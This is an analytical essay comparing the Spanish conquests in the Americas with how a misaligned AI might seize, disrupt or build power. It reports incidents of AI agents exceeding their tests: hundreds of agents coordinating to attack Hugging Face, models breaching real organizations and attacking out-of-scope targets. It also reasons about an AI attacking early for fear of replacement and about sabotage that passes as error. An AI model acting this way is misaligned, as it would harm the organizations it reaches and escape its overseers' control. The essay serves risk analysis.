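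CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reported that the intruders had also reached a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. They reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile-data network that a distribution company used to communicate with both sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. Two plants that look separate on a map of the grid may therefore share a connection that neither controls.

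The attack stopped a steam turbine and the system that treated the plant's water. A contractor was doing maintenance, so the staff assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs. They started this work while the intruders were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff could recover quickly because they were on site and had copies that the intruders had not destroyed. It took more than three months to find out how the intruders had got in.

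### Two failures without an attacker

A security product of the type that saved the large Polish plant had caused a worldwide outage in 2024. On 19 July the American company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty update that made their computers crash each time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

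The update spread automatically, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. It took about ten days to bring nearly all of them back. Ukraine's power companies had also sent people out to the equipment in 2015, but to a few dozen substations rather than millions of machines.

CrowdStrike could do this much damage because its customers' computers installed its updates without anyone approving them. Someone who took over such an update system would have much of the power Pizarro had at Cajamarca, since the machines would accept the orders as valid and carry them out. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing networks. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders spied on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They went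 undetected for roughly nine months because they broke nothing, whereas the attackers in Poland gave themselves away within hours.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began in a system with spare copies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its region in Northern Virginia has several separate groups of data centres, so that one can fail without the others. But computers throughout the region relied on the same address records to find DynamoDB, a widely used database service, and late on 19 October those records went blank. InfoQ (2025) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the automated system that maintained the records.

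AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that, for safety, AWS ran three copies of the program that updated the records, each in a different group of data centres. One copy fell behind and put an old set of addresses into use just as another was deleting old sets. The redundancy meant to keep the records available therefore helped to erase them, and engineers had to restore them by hand.

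The database service recovered in just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half because other Amazon services that relied on the database had built up faults and backlogs. Converge Digest counted more than 75 affected services, a few of which were still catching up that afternoon. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Signal and Amazon's own streaming service have little to do with each other, but they failed together because both ran on Amazon's cloud.

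### Three suppliers of AI models

AI models are becoming a shared component of the same sort. Companies that use large language models usually rent them from a developer and connect their own software to them. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that three developers received 88 percent of what businesses spent on this kind of access. They based the estimate on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers, weighted by company size.

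Tully and colleagues, who rank Anthropic first, work at Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and ranked OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of spending. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, also ranks OpenAI first, based on records from more than 20,000 organizations. The table includes the 2026 forecast that the chief information officers gave a16z, as reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

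| Estimate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, share of spending, late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| EMARKETER, large companies' forecast for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | 89% |
| Langfuse, share of recorded use, September 2025 | 55% | 7% | 13% | 76% |

The estimates differ widely on which company leads, but in all of them three companies hold most of the market. The Langfuse total may be too low, because its "other" category could include less popular models from the same three developers.

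Many large companies now use more than one AI supplier. In a16z's survey, 78 percent used OpenAI's models in their working systems and 44 percent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 percent used both. Using several suppliers makes a company less likely to lose all its AI at once, but more likely to let a harmful model into its systems. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. A company that uses one supplier has a 5 percent chance of exposure. A company that uses all three has a 14 percent chance of exposure to at least one flaw, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are flawed.

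### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The 1 in 8,000 figure is too optimistic if models from different companies tend to have the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions from one public leaderboard, the pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions from another, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

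Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size or shared the same underlying design. After allowing for these similarities, Kim and colleagues still found that more accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for buyers, who mostly want the most accurate models.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions. Many models, and probably many people, will pick a wrong answer that looks right, so random picking is a weak baseline. A mistake in the answer key would also increase agreement, because the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

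Kim and colleagues also simulated how this overlap could affect hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a model drawn at random from a varied set, about 20 percent got none, because the models tended to reject the same people.

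In another test, one model graded the others' answers. It scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted their mistakes whenever it had made the same ones. An office that uses one company's model to check another's would miss the mistakes that both models make.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the overlap was even larger. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

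Shared mistakes on an exam are weak evidence that two models share goals. Models that misread the same statute might still differ in whether they would deceive their users. The developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so a method that accidentally gave one company's model harmful goals might do the same at another, but these studies did not test for that. When offices use copies of a single model, however, every copy has the same flaws.

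### How an insider would differ from an invader

Cortés had to reach Tenochtitlan before he could seize Moctezuma. A model that a ministry, a bank and a grid operator all use already has accounts on their systems and permission to read their documents. If it were misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend, it would not have to break in. It would pass security checks, and its messages would come from its real accounts.

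The copies might also coordinate without communicating. The conquerors Kokotajlo describes had to persuade many people to settle on one leader, whereas two copies of one model would tend to make the same decision in the same situation. But copies in different offices would rarely be in the same situation, because each would have its own instructions and see only its own office's documents. A copy might therefore be unable to tell when the others were ready to act.

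Staff might not recognize sabotage. At the smaller Polish plant, they blamed a contractor for what was actually a deliberate attack, and a bad recommendation from a trusted assistant would look even more like an ordinary mistake. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, cites a review of 74 studies that found people become worse at oversight when an automated system gives them an answer.

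A misaligned model would also be easier to catch if it worked in many offices. Suppose 1,000 copies misbehave, and the people around each copy have an independent 0.1 percent chance of noticing. The chance that somebody notices at least one copy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and proof against one copy would cast suspicion on all of them. This helps only if offices tell one another what they find. The Polish plant reported its stoppage as routine, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day.

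If the model ran on its developer's servers, the developer could withdraw it from every customer at once, much faster than CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers. But every office that relied on the model would lose it at the same moment, so officials might hesitate to approve the withdrawal. The US military's AI suppliers already need approval before withdrawing a model.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, an airline that could not fly for days after the CrowdStrike update had lost control of its operations. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. After the CrowdStrike update, the governments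 of the affected countries continued to govern. A sudden failure of a shared model, however damaging, would probably also be a disruption rather than a takeover.

### How far governments and operators use the same models

There is plenty of evidence that governments use AI, but much less about which models they share. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees said they used AI at least several times a week. The survey counted anything respondents regarded as an AI application, so it doesn't measure how many relied on the same model. ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure and therefore has a reason to stress governments' dependence on it.

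The clearest overlap is in the American military, which reportedly used one supplier's model in two of the year's most sensitive operations. According to press articles that ARI cites, the military used Anthropic's Claude both in the raid that captured Maduro and in the campaign against Iran. The details of the Venezuelan operation are classified, and neither case shows that the model made decisions.

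Grid operators may be less exposed. They have long used machine learning to analyze data from sensors, meters and power plants, but much of that work uses specialized models that share little with a general-purpose chatbot. Companies are now extending generative AI to grid planning, operations and security, and the US Department of Energy has warned that generative AI's answers can vary unpredictably.

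Through software, one model can also affect many organizations, including some that don't use AI themselves. Programmers increasingly let AI write code that other companies run. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant, an extension with about 964,000 installations. The instructions did nothing because they contained a syntax error, not because any defence stopped them. ARI cites this case as evidence of how widely one compromised tool can spread.

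Many organizations may not know which AI models they depend on. According to Tully and colleagues, companies bought rather than built 76 percent of their AI applications in 2025, and two products from different vendors can run on the same model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in this supply chain could affect many otherwise unconnected organizations. They also describe how staff use unapproved and unrecorded "shadow AI" for tasks such as troubleshooting and analyzing incidents. A utility's list of approved suppliers would therefore understate how much it depends on the same models as neighbouring utilities.

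## What delay was worth, and what it would be worth against AI

The American peoples who had no single ruler held out longer than the Aztecs and Incas, but they too eventually lost their independence. Some gained a great deal from the extra time. The Mapuche of southern Chile won a treaty and about ten generations of self-rule. The Itza Maya of Nojpetén, who did have a king, stayed free for 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but most of them died within about ten years of their conquest.

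Delay might be worth much less against AI. AI systems improve within months, and copies of one system could attack many places at once, which Spain never had the men to do.

### What the Mapuche and the Chichimeca gained

The Mapuche used the first years of the war to learn how the Spaniards fought. Lautaro, who had served the Spaniards as a cavalry auxiliary, organized the first Mapuche horsemen. In 1553 he defeated Pedro de Valdivia, the conqueror of central Chile, whom the Mapuche captured and killed. Lautaro struggled to follow up his victories because custom called for long celebrations, after which his warriors went home. The Spaniards used this time to regroup.

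After the uprising of 1598 Spain gave up most of its conquests south of the Bío-Bío River, and from 1604 it kept a standing army on the frontier. One estimate puts Spanish military deaths in Chile at 29,000 by 1662. Spain made the treaty of 1641 with the Mapuche while it was fighting a revolt in Catalonia and needed its resources in Europe. In return for recognition, the Mapuche promised to support Spain against foreign powers.

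The treaty did not end the war. In 1651 Spanish officials got Mapuche delegates to accept much worse terms, including a ban on carrying weapons unless the Spaniards asked them to. A massive uprising followed in 1655. The fighting later shrank to occasional raids, and trade grew in the second half of the eighteenth century. By then the Mapuche herded cattle, sheep and horses over one of the largest territories any indigenous people had ever held in South America. Chile did not begin its advance until 1861, which was 263 years after the 1598 rising.

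Over 40 years, the Chichimeca of northern Mexico gained less, by raiding the silver road until peace was cheaper for Spain than war. They took or destroyed goods worth 32,000 pesos in 1553 and 40,000 pesos in 1554. A Spanish soldier earned 300 pesos a year, so either loss would have paid more than a hundred soldiers for a year. From 1567 Spain threatened the Chichimeca with death, mutilation or slavery, but its poorly paid soldiers caught slaves to add to their income, which gave more Chichimeca a reason to fight.

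In 1586 a new viceroy withdrew many of the soldiers and opened talks. One of the main negotiators was Miguel Caldera, a captain of Spanish and Guachichil descent (the Guachichiles were one of the Chichimeca nations). For decades after 1590, Spain sent the Chichimeca food, clothing and tools. It also persuaded 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle among them and teach them farming. The Chichimeca got better terms than the people of Tenochtitlan, but most of them gave up the nomadic life they had fought for, became Catholics and merged into the colonial population over several generations.

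Spain made peace on both frontiers because the wars cost more than they brought in. The Mapuche and the Chichimeca could bargain as long as they kept the wars expensive, even though they had no chance of driving the Spaniards out of the Americas.

### How the last independent peoples fell

In the 1690s Martín de Ursúa, the governor of Yucatán, built a road south toward the Itza. Their king, Kan Ekʼ, was at war with rival Maya rulers, and in December 1695 he offered to submit to Spain to strengthen his position. His rivals regarded this as treachery. Itza warriors still drove Spanish parties away from the lake early in 1696, but Ursúa arrived the next year with cannon. His men assembled a warship on the shore in 12 days. It carried 114 people and at least five guns. On 13 March 1697 they rowed it through a fleet of canoes and took the island capital.

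Estimates of the Maya population around the lake in 1697 range from 20,000 to 60,000. By 1708 about 6,000 Maya remained in central Petén. Disease killed most of the others, as it had killed many people in central Mexico in the sixteenth century. Independence postponed the worst of these deaths but did not make the Itza less vulnerable.

The Mapuche lost their independence to the Republic of Chile, which wanted their land for wheat. Chilean soldiers had repeating rifles, while the Mapuche had few firearms and fought mainly with spears, slings and bolas (weighted throwing cords). Colonel Cornelio Saavedra advanced by building lines of forts and paid salaries to friendly chiefs. Some Mapuche groups went to war, some declared themselves neutral and others sided with Chile.

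From 1869 the army burned houses and fields and took more than two million animals. The Mapuche avoided large battles and let the soldiers march through their country. This was less dangerous when they had little to lose in any one place, but by the nineteenth century they depended on their herds, and the loss of so many animals brought famine.

In 1879 Chile went to war with Peru and Bolivia and moved troops north, so the Mapuche began to plan a rising. But Chile had defeated Peru's main army by January 1881 and could send forces south again. When Mapuche chiefs asked the interior minister not to advance beyond the Cautín River, he told them Chile was occupying the whole territory. The chiefs agreed to attack together on 5 November, but one group mistakenly attacked two days early and alerted every garrison. Chile and its Mapuche allies put down most of the rising within days.

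Argentina was conquering the Mapuche on the other side of the Andes in the same years. Saavedra thought their freedom to cross the mountains was one of their main military strengths, and after 1881 Chile closed the passes with forts. It then confined the Mapuche to nearly 3,000 reserves totaling about 500,000 hectares.

The Mapuche were richer in 1881 than in 1641, but they had much less to bargain with. Spain needed its soldiers elsewhere in 1641, while in 1881 Chile could spare soldiers even before its war with Peru and Bolivia had ended. Chile's weapons had also improved far more than those of the Mapuche.

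### Attacks one after another and attacks all at once

Spain was slow to conquer scattered peoples partly because it had few men and had to keep reusing them. Valdivia entered Mapuche country in 1546 with 60 horsemen and turned back. He returned in 1550 with 200 men, then had to wait for reinforcements from Peru. Every fort he built needed a garrison, which left him fewer soldiers for the next advance, and after his death the Spaniards abandoned two forts to defend the town of Concepción. In Yucatán, many of Francisco de Montejo's soldiers deserted him in the 1530s when they heard about the gold of Peru.

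Suppose a conqueror needs two years to defeat each of ten independent peoples. The ten campaigns take twenty years with one army and two years with ten armies. Decentralization therefore adds eighteen years, but only if the conqueror has to fight the campaigns one after another.

An AI system may not have to attack its targets one at a time. A Spanish soldier took about twenty years to grow up and some months to cross the Atlantic, but a second copy of an AI system needs only a computer to run on. With enough computers, an AI could attack all ten targets in the same week.

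If the attacks all came at once, the defenders would also lose the chance to learn from one before facing the next. Lautaro knew how to fight cavalry because he had lived among the Spaniards, and the Chichimeca learned to ride during their long war.

But an attacker that attacks all its targets together can't use the people it defeats first as allies against the rest. Cortés beat the Tlaxcalans and then marched on Tenochtitlan with them. An AI that attacked everywhere at once would have to find its human allies beforehand, when any of them might report it.

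### AI agents against computer networks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the hacking ability of advanced AI models on a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed nearly ten with the same amount of computing. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

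If a model with that success rate attacked ten such networks independently, it would take three on average and have a 97 percent chance of taking at least one. Real networks could be much harder to take, because the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

In the institute's tests, increasing a model's computing budget tenfold increased the number of steps it completed by up to 59 percent. An attacker that spread one budget over ten networks might therefore complete about a third fewer steps in each than if it spent the whole budget on one. Spain would have lost far more by sending fifty men to each of ten places instead of five hundred to one. However, an attacker gains full control of a network only at the end of an attack, so ten unfinished attacks could be worth less than one that succeeds.

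In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

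The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate without being told to. It is weaker evidence of parallel conquest, because the 700 agents attacked one company and gained no lasting control over it.

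Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during tests it had set up wrongly. Some of these tests dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. In September the UK institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software supply chain. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. The simulation does not show how often the released version would do this, but it suggests that a newer model can be both more capable and more inclined to go beyond its task.

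### What would slow an AI that can copy itself

Copies need chips and electricity, which for now mostly belong to companies that can switch them off. Suppose an AI controls enough computing power to run 1,000 agents and needs 200 for each attack. It can carry out five attacks at a time, so the ten two-year campaigns would take four years instead of two. It would also have to leave agents behind to run each system it captured, much as Valdivia had to leave men in his forts. It could steal more computing power, but the owners might notice that their machines were busy or their bills had risen.

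Physical work is harder to speed up because an AI can't copy a repair crew, a power station or a chip factory. Suppose that each of the ten campaigns needs eighteen months of computer work, which the AI can do everywhere at once, and six months of physical work by a single team that has to go from place to place. The computer work would take eighteen months and the physical work five years, for a total of six and a half years. The AI could shorten this by persuading or paying more people to help, as native allies helped Cortés, but not by adding more agents.

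Defenders can also run AI systems in parallel to search many programs for flaws at once, and they have lawful access to their own code and equipment, which gives them an advantage before an attack. But someone must still fix each flaw, and some owners will be slow to install the fix. The UK institute's simulated network had no defenders, so its results do not show who would win such a contest. If the defenders used the same model as the attacker, their AI systems might share the attacker's aims.

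### What two years would buy

METR measures AI progress by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

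If the length of the tasks doubles every four months, it would double six times during a two-year delay, making the tasks 64 times longer. The table shows the increase for other delays and doubling rates.

| Length of delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
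| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

If the trend continues, the length of task that a model can complete half the time would grow 64-fold, from 16 hours to about half a year of full-time work. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

The model would not be 64 times as powerful either. Task length measures how much work a model can finish in tests, mostly of software tasks, and a model that fails half the time may still be bad at taking over. Power also depends on computers, money, equipment and whether other people obey. A model might spend an afternoon writing a perfect plan for running a port and still have no way to make the dockworkers follow it. It also matters whether the defenders have equally good models.

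Suppose the attacker and the defenders start out equal, but the attacker's strength doubles every four months and the defenders' every six. After two years the attacker is 64 times as strong as at the start and the defenders 16 times, so the attacker has a fourfold advantage. Suppose instead that the defenders use the first weeks to cut the attacker off from new chips and further training, so its strength stops growing. After two years, the defenders are roughly 16 times as strong as the attacker. The figures are invented, but they show why delay can favour either side.

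Delay therefore helps defenders most when they know they are under attack. If a model with hidden aims remained in ordinary use, its developer would keep improving it or use it to help train its successor. The defenders would have no reason to hurry, and the model would become more capable with each extra month.

Once people know, what they can do depends on how much time they have. Ukrainian crews restored electricity within hours of a cyberattack in 2015. CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten days to recover from the faulty update of 2024, and investigators in Poland needed more than three months to learn how intruders had entered a heat plant. A company can shut down one of its own models quickly, but governments may take years to agree on limits for everybody. A week's delay would allow time for a shutdown and some repairs, but almost certainly not for a treaty.

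A company that pauses briefly also falls only a little behind. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. On the four-month trend, a competitor that kept going would have increased the length of the tasks its models can complete by about 8 percent in that time. On the same trend, a two-year pause would put the company far behind unless its competitors stopped too.

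Delay also benefits the people who live through it, even if they lose afterward. Ten generations of Mapuche governed themselves, and Chile's later conquest of their descendants did not make those lives worse. Two years of delay would give everyone alive two more years of human self-government. But a permanent takeover would also affect everyone born later. If humans would otherwise govern themselves for another thousand years, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point is worth ten of those years on average, five times as much as the two-year delay.

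### Whether rival AIs would strike early

One argument for expecting a first attack to fail is that rival AIs might rush. Cortés set out against his patron's orders and wanted to conquer Mexico before another Spaniard did. An AI that expects competitors might likewise attack before it is strong enough to be confident of winning. It might also attack early because it fears its developer will soon replace it with a newer model.

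Suppose an AI would have a 30 percent chance of winning if it attacked today and a 60 percent chance if it could still attack in a year. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that a rival moves first and ends its opportunity, the chance that the opportunity lasts a year is 28 percent (0.9¹²). Waiting would then give the AI a 17 percent chance of winning, so it does better to attack now. If the monthly risk is 3 percent, waiting gives it about a 42 percent chance, so it does better to wait.

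An early attack is better for humans than a later one if they respond by improving their defences. They would have a 70 percent chance of defeating an AI that attacked today, compared with 40 percent if it waited. But if three rival AIs attacked early, one after another, and humans did not improve their defences in between, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent, which is lower than the chance of defeating one AI that had waited.

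Kokotajlo doubts that rivalry would protect the defenders. Pizarro's men fought a civil war against other Spaniards before they finished conquering Peru. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca against a rival's orders, and his enemies at home later had him demoted. Both still defeated much larger opponents. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another. We can tell from the Spanish and Portuguese examples that rivalry doesn't always stop a conquest, but not how often it does.

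Rivalry among Spaniards did help the Itza for a time. In 1695 the authorities in Guatemala secretly sent an expedition to reach the lake before Ursúa's men arrived from Yucatán. It had only 70 Spanish soldiers and soon turned back. The next year Guatemala sent another, and the Itza killed 87 of its members. Both expeditions were too small, and each colony knew little about what the other was doing.

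The Itza had a year after that victory to prepare for the next attack. By the end of 1696 their leaders were so divided that they could not organize a common defence.

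## Whether an AI would need to capture anything

Pizarro seized Atahualpa because he wanted the Incas' gold, food and labour, and he could get them only while the Inca state kept working. In the argument drawn from the Spanish conquests, an AI is in the same position. But an AI might gain control without taking over an existing centre. People might hand over their decisions to AI systems a few at a time, or AI systems might build their own power stations and factories, or destroy humanity outright. If one of these routes is the most likely, the layout of today's grids and payment networks matters less.

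Accounts of such futures often skip steps. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) noted a lack of concrete explanations of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. The better accounts give steps, but each includes at least one that nobody has shown to be likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and state, with no seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for more than a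 century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because of this dependence.

AI could, in stages, remove the need to capture anything. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that insist on checking every decision it makes lose business to those that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without. As wages shrink, consumers have less to spend, and companies sell more to one another. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to give citizens a say. The companies that gain most can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

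Suppose workers receive 60 percent of an economy's income and lose 5 percent of their remaining share to AI each year. Their share never falls by more than three percentage points in a year, but it drops to about 22 percent after 20 years and under 5 percent after 50. If the economy also grows by 10 percent a year, total wages more than double in the first 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer but have less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic goods.

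Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion from economic theory in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their definition of an AI takeover includes cases where people voluntarily give up their decisions to cut costs or keep up with competitors. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' lack social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people interpret a technology, organize for or against it and change its course. In these accounts, each change makes the next one worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička thinks is implausible. He points out that a rumour can ruin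 a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI is able to disempower them.

Jedlička's objection gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to doubt the outcome, because people who resist can still lose. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that although a state might try to protect human jobs, companies would use their growing wealth to change its policy. Neither they nor Jedlička show that one side would always win.

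Workers, like the Mapuche and the Chichimeca, can bargain only while their resistance hurts the other side. A strike costs an employer much less once it has replaced the workers. The outcome may therefore depend on timing, because people would have the most power to stop the process in its early years, when they had the least evidence of where it was heading.

### An industrial base of its own

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, describes how AI systems might defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumes that developers use about 10³⁰ calculations to train the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computers that trained it could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of its work, enough to run roughly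 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, doubts that companies would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers, or that most industries could use them. Its author still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible.

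Karnofsky concedes that people who realized what was happening could shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need property of their own, where they could safely run computers and build equipment. Human allies might own it on paper, or the AIs might hide their activity on a company's servers. He compares the AIs to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks until enough of them can rise together. Once the AIs' base was strong enough, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

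Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give AI a much larger advantage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares imagines AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves, and build their own infrastructure and technology. Such AIs would have little reason to take over a human power station if they could quickly build a better one.

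In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) studied how quickly AIs could build, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. From American data for 402 industries, he estimated that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them. Robots remove that limit because factories can make them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

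His estimate assumes AI that can do any human work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that. The early years would also be slower, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time because power plants need so much capital. But he assumes no new technology, which probably makes his long-run estimate too low.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* links this growth to the risk of takeover, because many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. It also argues that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, so robots may not be necessary at first. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

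The difference between these speeds matters a lot for a base that starts small. The table shows how long such a base would take to match today's industry in size.

| Time the base takes to double | Starting at 0.1% of today's industry | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| One year | 10 years | 7 years |
| 20 months (Binder's figure if half of output goes to consumers) | 17 years | 11 years |

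At Binder's speed, the base would remain smaller than the surrounding economy for years and would have to buy machine tools, chips and electricity from it. Such a factory complex is hard to hide. Its owners could instead operate openly and attract investors, because robot factories would be very profitable. But then the complex would be part of the ordinary economy, with human owners, regulators and creditors, and an AI would still have to take it from them. A separate base is therefore plausible mainly if growth is much faster than Binder's data imply, or if the AI already has a government on its side.

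### The claim that AI would destroy humanity

Soares expects that everyone on Earth would die if people built sufficiently powerful AI, including people in the remote Amazon. He argues that this would happen without the AI hating anyone, because most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world and "most transformations of the world aren't survivable", since humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a similar danger, in which industrial expansion kills people by default and the AI doesn't care enough about them to prevent it.

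An AI may give up very little by sparing humans. In a reply to the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reader guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. An AI with even a slight preference for sparing people might accept that. The reader still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent, so the argument is a reason to doubt that mass killing is nearly certain, but it isn't very reassuring.

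*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. Levin expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction.

All of these are guesses about the motives of systems that don't exist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) instead ask, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, what an argument for extinction would have to prove. A hazard must cause serious effects, the effects must spread widely, and people must fail to stop them. The result must be a catastrophe for civilization as a whole, and survivors must then fail to adapt or recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. For illustration, if each of six steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 26 percent chance. The paper gives no probabilities, and other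 sequences could add to the risk.

They stress that people live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. But a few scattered survivors might never regain any influence over the world. Sienicki and Sienicki treat that loss of influence as separate from extinction, since it could be permanent without anyone dying.

### Why an AI might keep the power stations running

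An AI that destroyed humanity today would soon stop working. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test for when this would change. AI systems would pass, and count as self-sufficient, if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and build the machines that do all of this. Cotra says today's systems clearly cannot pass the test.

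Until then, an AI that wanted to last would have a strong reason to preserve power stations, chip factories and their workers, which puts it in a position close to Pizarro's. But it might not have to seize anything. Companies already build data centres and buy electricity for AI systems because they expect to profit, and they would keep doing so for an AI that seemed useful and harmless.

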